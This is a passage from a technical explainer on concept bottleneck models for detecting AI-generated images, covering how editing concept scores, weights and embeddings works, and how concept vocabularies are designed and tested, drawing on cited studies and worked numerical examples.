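| delete the concept and retrain | all | no simple formula, because every gate and weight may change |

Deleting a class weight sets w′ to 0. For a single image, this has the same effect as closing the gate, but it also applies to every other image.

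In the earlier worked example, "glitch artifacts" had a score of 0.22 and a weight of 15, and the detector gave the image a 92% probability of being synthetic. Correcting the score to 0.10 lowers the logit by 1.8 and the probability to 67%. Closing the concept's gate instead lowers the logit by 3.3 and the probability to 31%. Halving the weight lowers the probability to 70%, but also halves the concept's contribution for every other image. Correcting the score for "heavy vignetting" has no effect, because that concept's gate is already closed.

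These edits don't change the image embedding, from which the model computes all the gates and other scores. Any other concept that responds to the same property will therefore still respond to it.

### Correcting a score

In the x-ray experiment by Koh and colleagues, correcting two concepts cut the grading error by about a quarter. The corrected values came from the dataset's annotations, made mostly by a single radiologist, and not from people working with the model. The experiment therefore shows how much corrections can help when they are right.

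Replacing a model's concept scores with the true values can make its predictions worse. Koh and colleagues trained one model to put much more emphasis on the grade than on the concepts, so its scores matched the true concepts less well. Correcting these scores slightly increased the error, presumably because the final layer had adapted to what they actually contained. Koh and colleagues could not explain why corrections were also less effective when the final layer was linear, as it is in the detectors' concept models, even though accuracy before correction was similar.

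With CLIP, a person also can't be sure what value to enter. A radiologist can grade a bone spur, but nobody knows what similarity CLIP should give a picture without glitches. Zero would be wrong, because CLIP's similarities are nearly always positive. Koh and colleagues faced a similar problem with their bird model, whose final layer used raw scores. They entered the 5th percentile of the training scores for an absent attribute and the 95th for a present one. When they rebuilt the model to use probabilities, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

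### Changing the weights

Unlike a correction, which fixes one verdict, an edit to a class weight changes the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such edits in 10 scenarios with a known bias. In one, every training picture of a table also showed a dog, but no test picture of a table did. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero, with or without rescaling the remaining positive weights to keep their total the same. They also tried this on a hybrid model, which adds a second classifier that works directly on the embedding.

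| Edit | Accuracy of the bottleneck | Accuracy of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| none | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| misleading weight set to zero | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| the same, with rescaling | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| fine-tuning on images like the test images | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Deletion alone achieved only 3 of the 20 percentage points that fine-tuning gained. Rescaling helped because deleting a large positive weight puts a class at a disadvantage against the others. Similarly, in a detector with one output, deleting a weight that favoured "synthetic" lowers the logits of many images, so the operator may also have to move the threshold.

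The hybrid gained less, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that its second classifier still contained information about the misleading concept. The gates in a detector's concept model could have the same effect, because they also work directly on the embedding.

An operator may not know which concept is misleading. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this case with 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, who didn't know what the bias was. Each volunteer saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for a class and chose which to delete. On average, they deleted three or four concepts in 34 seconds, which raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. The hybrid improved by nearly as much as the bottleneck this time, so letting a model bypass the concepts doesn't always weaken an edit.

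This is good evidence that names can guide useful edits. But a person can easily see that a cat has nothing to do with whether a picture shows a keyboard. It is much harder to judge whether clean framing is fair evidence that an image is synthetic, and a person can't settle that from a list of weights.

Smaller edits can correct individual mistakes. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, built a bottleneck from visual patterns that an algorithm found inside an existing network, keeping 42 per image. They showed GPT-4o a misclassified picture with its main concepts and asked it to propose new weights. Some proposals were so strong that they caused new errors, so the researchers searched for a multiplier between 0 and 1 to scale each one.

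The three reported successes include a picture of a sea turtle that the model had misclassified as a volcano. Each successful edit slightly increased one weight for the correct class. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 79.322% to at most 79.328%, or about three more correct pictures in 50,000. The edits therefore did no measurable harm, but three selected examples don't show how often the method works. They also don't show that it can remove an unwanted cue, since all three edits strengthened a concept.

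### A deleted cue can return

Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not retrain their models after deleting a concept. Retraining on the same biased pictures could have taught the models to use other concepts in place of the deleted one.

Suppose a detector uses two cues, clean framing with a weight of 20 and high clarity with a weight of 5, and both gates are always open. In the training data, the clarity score is always 0.8 times the framing score. The operator deletes framing because the detector keeps flagging professional photographers' work.

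To test the result, the operator takes a photograph that scores 0 on both cues and crops out the clutter at its edges. This raises the framing score to 0.10. It also raises the clarity score to 0.08, because the two cue directions overlap.

| Detector | Framing weight | Clarity weight | Logit after cropping | Probability of "synthetic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 20 | 5 | 2.4 | 92% |
| framing deleted | 0 | 5 | 0.4 | 60% |
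| retrained without framing | 0 | 30 | 2.4 | 92% |

Before cropping, the logit is 0 and the probability 50% in all three cases. Deleting framing greatly reduces the effect of the crop, but retraining restores it completely. With a weight of 30 on clarity, the retrained detector gives every image its original logit, so its accuracy is unchanged even though framing no longer appears in its explanations. If the framing and clarity scores were less closely related, only part of the effect would return.

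The scores might instead be related only because photographers who frame their pictures well also take clear ones. Cropping would then leave the clarity score at 0, and the retrained detector really would have stopped responding to framing. But it would still flag the professionals' pictures because they are clear, so the operator's original problem would remain.

### How to tell whether a cue is gone

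Neither the list of concepts nor the accuracy can settle this. The test needs pairs of images that differ only in the cue, and it compares their logits:

Δa = a(image with the cue) − a(same image without it)

If the cue is gone, Δa should be close to zero for each pair, among both real and synthetic images. An average near zero isn't enough, because positive and negative effects can cancel out. Because cropping changes an image's size as well as its framing, the operator should also compare each crop with a control crop that removes the same area but leaves the clutter in.

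Schrodi and colleagues similarly tested a concept score by removing the blade from a picture of a saw. The matching concept's score fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25, so the concept responds to the blade, but the remaining score may partly reflect the rest of the picture.

### Does a clear name make a good control?

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured separately how well the name of a sparse autoencoder's unit fits and how well the unit works as a control. A sparse autoencoder is a network that encodes an embedding as a few active units out of many thousands, then rebuilds the embedding from them. Theirs had 65,536 units and took its embeddings from the same version of CLIP that Willi and colleagues use.

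They gave each unit the name that best matched the images that activated it. To test whether a unit could control a model's output, they gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and set the unit to a high value. They then asked LLaVA what the image showed and compared its one-word answer with the unit's name.

Only 19% of the units scored above average on both how well their names fitted and how well they worked as controls. The two measures were nearly unrelated. Of the units whose names fitted better than average, 49% were also better than average as controls, compared with 41% of the rest.

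Kulkarni and colleagues then removed more than half of the units, those with the lowest combined scores, and added new ones trained to match user-specified concepts. The new units had better-fitting names than the old ones that remained (0.32 against 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1) but were slightly worse as controls (0.23 against 0.26). They steered models that generate text or images, so these numbers don't apply to a detector. In a linear bottleneck, a concept's effect on the logit is known exactly, but what the concept measures is uncertain.

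### Erasing a concept from the embedding

Closing a gate removes one term from the logit. Erasing a concept from the embedding goes further, because all the scores and gates then have to work without it. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use erasure to find out which concepts a prediction depends on. One of their methods changes the embedding e as little as possible while setting the erased concept's score to zero and keeping the other scores:

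r = e − C G⁺ (Cᵀe − t),  G = CᵀC

The columns of C are the concept embeddings, t lists the desired scores, and G⁺ is a generalised inverse of G.

Erasing a concept is awkward when it overlaps with another. Suppose two concepts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an image has the embedding (0.5, 0.5), which gives it scores of 0.5 and 0.7. Removing the first concept's direction leaves (0, 0.5), and the second score falls to 0.4. The formula instead changes the embedding to (0, 0.875), which keeps the second score at 0.7. In the framing example, keeping the clarity score unchanged would also keep the information about framing that it contains. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that erasure can in practice alter concepts it was meant to preserve.

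They searched for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a prediction when everything else is erased, and for the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. For pictures that a standard network had correctly classified as cars, one search found an average of about 550 sets per image that preserve the prediction and 1,600 that change it when erased. Because so many different sets can each preserve a prediction, deleting one concept will often leave it unchanged. An operator wouldn't have to read all the sets, since ten or fewer were enough to cover every image in most of the cases they studied.

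The names of the erased concepts still need checking. When CLIP classified satellite pictures as annual crops, two of the most widely applicable explanations were "fairy" and "coal".

The search would also need changes before it could work on a detector. To save time, it assumes that restoring an erased concept never overturns the original verdict. Canizales and colleagues found support for this assumption in their models, but it fails when some concepts count against the verdict. In the worked example, balanced saturation alone gives a logit of 1.2, which means "synthetic". Restoring the muted palette lowers the logit to −0.8, which means "real".

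### Removing features without using names

In *Improving Interpretability and Robustness for the Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Gaintseva, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) edited CLIP-based detectors of synthetic images to keep whatever helped a detector trained on one generator recognise images from another.

One method takes two generators and repeatedly deletes the number in the embedding whose removal most improves transfer between them. It could delete over 90% of the numbers before transfer got worse. This method was tested only on generators that had played no part in the search. The other method uses CLIP's attention heads, parallel components that each add something to the final embedding. It selects the three heads that transfer best and trains a new classifier on their output alone. Its test was less strict, because it left out only one of the two generators used to select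 the heads. Both tests were repeated with different pairs of generators.

| Encoder | Average transfer accuracy, unedited | After deleting numbers | With three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| smaller CLIP | 72% | 74–76% | 67–79% |
| larger CLIP | 78% | 79–81% | 67–81% |

Deleting numbers helped in every case, if only slightly. In one case, 47 numbers worked better than all 768. Selecting heads was less reliable, helping in nine of ten cases with the smaller encoder but in only one of six with the larger. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that suppressing harmful heads also improves CLIP on other tasks.

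Neither method lets an operator choose which cue to remove, because the deleted numbers have no labels and the heads were labeled only after they were selected. One of the best heads was closest to phrases such as "Generated image", but the similarity was only about 0.07.

Names may be useful for finding faults in the training data, rather than for editing the detector. Gaintseva and colleagues compared the weights of each unedited detector with the embeddings of individual words. For a detector trained on StarGAN, which generates faces, the nearest word was "schwarzenegger", which they interpret as a sign of bias in the training data. They also found that detectors whose weights closely matched a word tended to transfer worse, so they recommend building training sets in which the difference between real and synthetic images doesn't resemble any understandable word. The pattern is tentative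 because it rests on about ten generators.

### Changing the data instead

Rebuilding the training data can prevent a detector from using a removed cue through another concept. If real and synthetic images are equally well framed, framing no longer helps to separate them, so training doesn't reward using it through clarity or any other concept. Grommelt and colleagues took this approach when they removed compression and size biases, and *Defake-o3* did so by matching aesthetic scores.

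Pairing each photograph with a synthetic image made from its caption does the same for subject matter. Willi and colleagues cite earlier work in which such pairs made CLIP-based detectors more reliable. But pairing balances only what the caption preserves. The synthetic images in SynthCLIC are still better framed than their source photographs, so training on them still rewards a detector for using framing. To correct this, someone would have to add well-framed photographs or badly framed synthetic images.

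This is slower than deleting a weight and requires knowing the cue in advance. Gaintseva and colleagues, for example, noticed that their detectors often mistook high-resolution photographs for synthetic images, and suggested lowering the resolution of some synthetic training images. Selecting features by transfer doesn't require knowing the cue, but it may discard useful cues along with misleading ones.

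### What Willi and colleagues conclude

Willi and colleagues write that their concept models "should not be treated as a unique or controllable decomposition of the detector". One reason is that the concept model is separate from the linear detector, so editing the concept model cannot correct the detector.

The concept model would also be hard to control if it were itself used as the detector. The selected concepts change with the random seed, so an edit planned for one trained model may not apply to another. The effect of an edit also depends on the sparsity weight, because a stronger penalty leaves fewer active concepts with larger class weights.

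These findings are better evidence against uniqueness than against control. Willi and colleagues did not report correcting a score, forcing a gate shut, editing a weight, or deleting a concept and retraining. They also didn't test a detector on images that differ in only one cue. An edit to one trained model might therefore work well, even if a model trained with another seed needed a different edit. Willi and colleagues could start by cropping the 428 real test photographs in SynthCLIC and measuring how the logits respond to the crop before and after each of the four operations.

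## How should a vocabulary be designed and tested?

A designer can write a vocabulary before training, or search a trained model for recurring patterns and name them. Most vocabularies written before training come from one of four sources.

| Source | How the list comes about | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| experts | specialists list the signs they already use | slow to make and often incomplete |
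| a language model | someone prompts it for features and filters the answers | phrases that no picture can show or that the encoder doesn't recognise |
| a general set of descriptions | the designer reuses a ready-made list | may lack the words a task needs |
| frequent words | the designer takes common caption words and removes duplicates | many common but irrelevant words |

Koh and colleagues used an expert list of arthritis signs. Language models can easily write lists for other tasks, but those lists can include things a picture can't show. In a list generated for a collection of skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" and "medical report", the second of which never appeared in the data. They also measured how well a concept layer could learn a language model's list for bird photographs. The average AUROC for recognising a concept was 0.62, and the worst tenth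 of the concepts averaged 0.46, below chance. An object detector had supplied the concept labels, so labelling mistakes may partly explain the low scores.

TextSpan is a general set of 3,498 image descriptions. A list this long can span CLIP's whole shared space, so good accuracy in an ungated bottleneck is little evidence that the descriptions suit the task.

To build a frequent-word list, Canizales and colleagues started from about 13,000 common caption words and kept only those in a curated dictionary, which removed words like "the" and "in". They dropped the rarer of any two words whose text embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9, as well as words too close to the class names, leaving 1,500 words. Such lists can still contain near-synonyms. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, report that synonyms can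 make the similarities uniformly positive, so that a model detects too many concepts in each image. They add a learned gate for each concept to shorten the list.

### Finding the concepts first

A vocabulary written in advance may include concepts that the encoder doesn't represent. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) instead first find directions that CLIP uses and then look for words to describe them.

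Their sparse autoencoder computes a long list of activations h from an embedding a, and a reconstruction â from those activations:

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ a),  â = W_Dᵀ h

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

‖â − a‖² + λ Σ_m h_m

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activations, so only a few units are active for each image. Each unit has a dictionary vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

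The penalty favors giving recurring directions their own units. Suppose many images have the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Two units with the dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it with activations of 0.6 and 0.8, for a penalty of 1.4λ. A single unit with the vector (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with an activation of 1, for a penalty of λ. If the pattern is common enough, training will produce a unit for it.

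Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a large image collection without labels. To name a unit, they compared its dictionary vector with CLIP's embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words and chose the closest word. They then used the units' activations as concept scores for a linear classifier with sparse weights.

Low similarity between a unit and its word can indicate a bad name. Rao and colleagues found that names were more accurate when this similarity was high. In their user study, people also found it easier to see what a unit's top images had in common when its word was a close match.

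Naming a unit by its nearest word requires an encoder that shares a space with text. De Santis and colleagues avoided this requirement by training an autoencoder on the features of an ordinary image classifier and having GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, name the units. For each unit, they showed GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activated it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that didn't. Half of the second group closely resembled the first, which should help GPT-4.1 identify what sets the first group apart. They instructed it not to use class names.

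De Santis and colleagues treat the resulting name as a hypothesis, so they have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. They then train a new concept layer on these labels instead of using the autoencoder's unit as the concept. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or about $27 for a vocabulary of 168 concepts.

### Accuracy at equal sparsity

De Santis and colleagues compared vocabularies at equal sparsity, with an average of five concepts covering 95% of the contributions to a class score.

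| Source of the concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| no concepts (original network) | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| language model, with CLIP's scores as the training signal (Label-Free) | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| language model, with labels from an object detector | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| discovered in CLIP, named by nearest word (Discover-then-Name) | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
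| discovered in the original network, named and labelled by GPT-4.1 | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

The two discovered vocabularies came first and last, so discovery alone doesn't explain the results. Discover-then-Name works only with CLIP, while the other models used networks trained for each task. Its disadvantage on ImageNet also disappeared when the models could use more concepts. It averaged 70.0% over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, compared with 69.1% for Label-Free.

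Better labels may matter as much as better concepts. On the bird dataset, accuracy was 11 points higher with an object detector's labels than with CLIP's scores, even though both concept lists came from a language model. The most accurate model, which used both discovered concepts and new labels from GPT-4.1, gained less than five points more.

De Santis and colleagues count the concepts that contribute to each score. This suits detectors because it allows a larger vocabulary, from which different images can use different concepts. An older measure counts the nonzero weights per class, so a limit of five would restrict a detector with one output to five concepts in total.

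*Concepts from Representations* compares models that all use the same CLIP encoder, although it doesn't hold the number of concepts constant. Average accuracy over 11 tasks was 87.0% with discovered concepts, 85.7% with concepts written by GPT-3, and 87.4% for a linear classifier without concepts. A multimodal language model named the discovered concepts and filtered out any that were invisible, unhelpful or likely shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. Filtering out shortcuts would be risky in a detector, because a user may want the explanation to reveal them.

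### Are the names more reliable?

Finding concepts before naming them mostly just delays the choice of words. Peirone and colleagues make this criticism of sparse autoencoders and add that the labels may be oversimplified or too broad. Rao and colleagues choose names from a list of single words, so a unit that responded to clean framing could not be named "clean framing".

Retraining a unit on labels, as De Santis and colleagues do, should make it follow its name more closely, but the unit may then no longer match the pattern the original network used. They acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended or relies on something correlated with it.

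The method used to discover concepts also affects their names. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek et al., 2026) replaces the autoencoder with a rotation of the embedding space, chosen so that a few coordinates are enough to rebuild each embedding, and names each coordinate after its nearest word. For a picture of a dog, this produced "dog", "husky" and "wolf", while a recent sparse autoencoder produced words such as "marley" and "petrol". Participants asked to select the words that fitted a picture chose more from the rotation method. This is good evidence that the words describe the pictures, but a coordinate named "wolf" could still be responding to fur or snow.

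Discovering concepts with an autoencoder can reveal that the model uses a direction with no good name, which a fixed list can't do. But the autoencoder may miss the direction that matters for detection, because it learns to reconstruct the whole embedding and a faint generator trace may contribute too little to get its own unit. Training the autoencoder on features from a network already adapted to detection should reduce this risk.

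### A detector with image patches instead of words

In *Forensic Concept*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a detector whose concepts have no names. They first adapted the image encoder DINOv3 to separate real images from synthetic ones. They then divided each training image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and estimated which 20 patches most influenced the verdict. They clustered the embeddings of the selected patches into 200 groups. The centre of each group is one concept, and together the centres form a codebook. A user sees each concept as a collage of the patches whose embeddings are closest to it.

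The patches that influenced the detector were scattered across backgrounds, textures and smooth areas, whereas a cat and dog classifier concentrated on parts such as eyes and ears. Patches in the same group had similar textures or edges, and the patterns recurred across generators. A photographic vocabulary has few words for such patterns.

Adding a branch that classifies images by their codebook scores improved accuracy on all three benchmarks:

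| Benchmark | Without the concept branch | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| images from GANs | 87.3% | 90.1% |
| Chameleon | 83.7% | 84.4% |

GenImage's real and synthetic images differ in compression, so a detector could use that difference to tell them apart. When Zhou and colleagues compressed the test images as JPEGs, their detector's accuracy on GenImage stayed at 91.8%, while a CLIP-based detector's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 50.5%. Their detector therefore doesn't seem to depend on the compression difference. They didn't run this test on DINOv3 without the concept branch, so the robustness may come from the encoder.

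An ordinary classifier runs alongside the concept branch, so the concepts don't form a bottleneck. Clustering sets the starting values of the 200 directions, but training then adjusts them, so a direction may no longer match the collage that represents it.

A codebook from one network can improve a detector based on another. Zhou and colleagues built a codebook from a diffusion model's internal features and used it in a new branch of a CLIP-based detector. Average accuracy on GenImage rose from 83.7% to 88.2%, and on Midjourney images it rose from 70.4% to 85.9%. A codebook from CLIP's own patches raised the average only to 84.6%. Zhou and colleagues argue that a codebook transfers better when its source network groups patches much as the diffusion model does. EfficientNet is a counterexample, because its groupings matched the diffusion model's poorly but its codebook was second best (87.5%).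 Testing a codebook of random vectors would show how much of the gain comes from the added branch alone.

An unnamed concept can't mislead users with the wrong word, but they have to interpret its collage of image patches themselves. One person may see smooth skin where another sees low contrast. Unnamed concepts are also harder to test. An experimenter can test "film grain" by adding grain to a photograph, but a collage doesn't specify what to change. Properties of the whole picture, such as framing, are hard to show in a patch.

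### An entropy score for a vocabulary

Tapli and colleagues propose a way to assess a vocabulary before training a bottleneck. For each image, they take the similarities to all the concepts from a vision-language model, standardise them and keep the 100 highest. The softmax function turns these into positive shares p that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of the shares, averaged over the images:

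H = −Σ_m p_m log p_m

Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out. With three concepts, standardised similarities of 3, 0 and 0 give an entropy of 0.37, while three equal values give the maximum of 1.10. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally active concepts, here 1.4 and 3. The table converts Tapli and colleagues' results in the same way, so the maximum is 100.

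| Vocabulary | ImageNet100 | Birds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| relevant concepts | 39 | 74 | 22 |
| words from Roman law | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| random strings | 96 | 95 | 96 |

The relevant vocabulary scored best on every dataset, but only by a small margin on the bird dataset, even though the relevant concepts there were human-annotated attributes. Tapli and colleagues warn against a universal threshold because the distribution of similarities differs between vision-language models. A designer should therefore compare a vocabulary with random strings in the same model.

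A vocabulary can score well without being suited to detection. A list of objects would probably score well on SynthCLIC because each picture shows only a few of them, but the real and synthetic versions mostly show the same objects. Photographic cues such as sharpness and saturation could score badly even if they are useful, because every picture has them to some degree.

A second version of the score averages the standardised similarities within each class first, but it may also miss useful cues. Suppose that, among synthetic images, half of the 168 cues average half a standard deviation above their overall mean and the other half average the same amount below it. These differences could help a detector considerably, yet the entropy over all 168 cues would still equal that of about 150 equally active cues.

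### Erasing the whole vocabulary

Canizales and colleagues test a vocabulary by erasing all its concepts from each image's embedding and measuring the share of images whose predicted class changes. They call the vocabulary "α-suitably sized" if that share is at least a threshold α. When a prediction doesn't change, the model can still make it from information outside the vocabulary.

They used this test to shorten their list of 1,500 words. With CLIP as the classifier and words ranked by how strongly they were active in the images, 150 words were enough to change at least 75% of predictions with all three erasure methods. With words ranked by their frequency in captions, it took 650. With 50 words, one erasure method changed 87.5% of predictions, while the other two changed fewer than half.

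One change the test needs for a detector is to measure AUROC after erasure, because verdicts can stay the same even when erasure removes all useful information. In that case, a linear detector gives every image the same logit. If that logit means "synthetic", every image the detector had already called synthetic keeps its verdict.

The test also needs a control with random strings. Erasing enough random directions removes the whole embedding, so a meaningless vocabulary can pass if it is large enough. Erasing the photographic cues should lower AUROC more than erasing the same number of random directions.

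### How many concepts are enough?

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, analyse a simplified bottleneck mathematically. Its inputs vary equally in all d directions, the correct answer is a linear function of them, and there are n training examples. If R₀ is the expected error without concepts, their formula for the error with M concepts is

R = [1 − n(d − M) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] R₀ + n [1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] ε

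Here ε is the squared length of the part of the ideal direction that lies outside the concepts' span. The first term is smaller for a short vocabulary. The second term comes from missing concepts and grows with the number of examples. A designer should therefore remove redundant concepts, but only if the remaining ones still span the useful directions.

The formula is more useful for identifying these trade-offs than for estimating their size. If a single concept completely determines the answer, one noise-free example is enough to learn its weight, so the error should be zero, but the formula gives almost R₀. The formula also doesn't account for the benefit of well-chosen words when data are scarce, which the food-picture experiment showed.

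Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also consider confounders, which are properties that accompany a label by accident, such as the brightness of the real photographs in SynthBuster+. In their model, a concept introduces more bias the more its direction overlaps with a confounder's. A designer can check for this overlap by comparing each cue direction with the embeddings of known confounders.

Their analysis of noise supports leaving out cues that CLIP scores inaccurately. If the errors in a cue's scores vary as much as the true scores do, its learned weight is half what it should be. The weights of the other cues also become biased, so one unreliable cue can distort the whole explanation.

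### A procedure for a detector

These methods can be combined into a procedure for building a vocabulary of opposites. Most of the published support comes from general image classification.

| Step | Published support |
|---|---|
| 1. Draft pairs of opposites | yes, including the 168 pairs for detectors |
| 2. Check each pair on images that differ only in that attribute | related tests on object parts, such as removing the blade from a picture of a saw |
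| 3. Merge duplicates | yes, usually by comparing text embeddings |
| 4. Compare with random words | yes, and Tapli and colleagues want comparisons with irrelevant words to become standard |
| 5. Measure the gap to a linear detector | yes, including on SynthCLIC |
| 6. Inspect the errors for missing concepts | yes, as automatic methods for general classification |

In an example with invented numbers, a designer collects 60 pairs from photographers, a language model and the units of a sparse autoencoder. Because CLIP handles "no" badly, the designer writes "clean rendering" instead of "no glitch artifacts". The designer also splits saturation into two pairs, since a picture can have too much or too little of it.

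In the second step, the designer copies 200 real photographs, changing one attribute in each copy, for example by blurring it, adding grain or darkening the corners. The matching cue score should move in the right direction for nearly every photograph. The designer also records how the other scores change. If blurring changes the "clean framing" score as much as the "sharp detail" score, the designer rewords or removes the framing cue. Some pairs, such as those describing a documentary look, can't be tested with a simple edit, so the designer marks them as untested. After this step, 41 pairs remain.

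Next, the designer looks for duplicate cues by comparing their text embeddings and by correlating their scores across the training images. The cutoff for text embeddings depends on the encoder. Canizales and colleagues used a similarity of 0.9, and De Santis and colleagues used 0.98 with a different encoder. Averaging the scores of the closest pairs reduces the 41 cues to 30.

The designer then trains a bottleneck without gates, because gates could bypass the words, and it reaches an AUROC of 0.80. Ten bottlenecks, each with 30 pairs of random strings, score between 0.71 and 0.76, so the chosen words contribute something that random directions don't. A score of 0.74 would have been no evidence in favour of the photographic vocabulary.

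A linear detector in the same shared space reaches 0.89. The gap of 0.09 is somewhat wider than the gap for the 168 cues on SynthCLIC.

To find missing concepts, the designer collects images that the linear detector classifies correctly and the bottleneck doesn't. Many of them contain shop signs with garbled lettering, so the designer drafts the pair "legible lettering" and "garbled lettering" and runs the same checks on it. *Concepts from Representations* mentions two methods that automate this search, one by adding concepts step by step and the other by searching an open vocabulary for missing ones.

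Choosing words in response to errors is a form of training, so the designer needs a final set of test images, preferably from a generator and a photo collection not used in the earlier steps.
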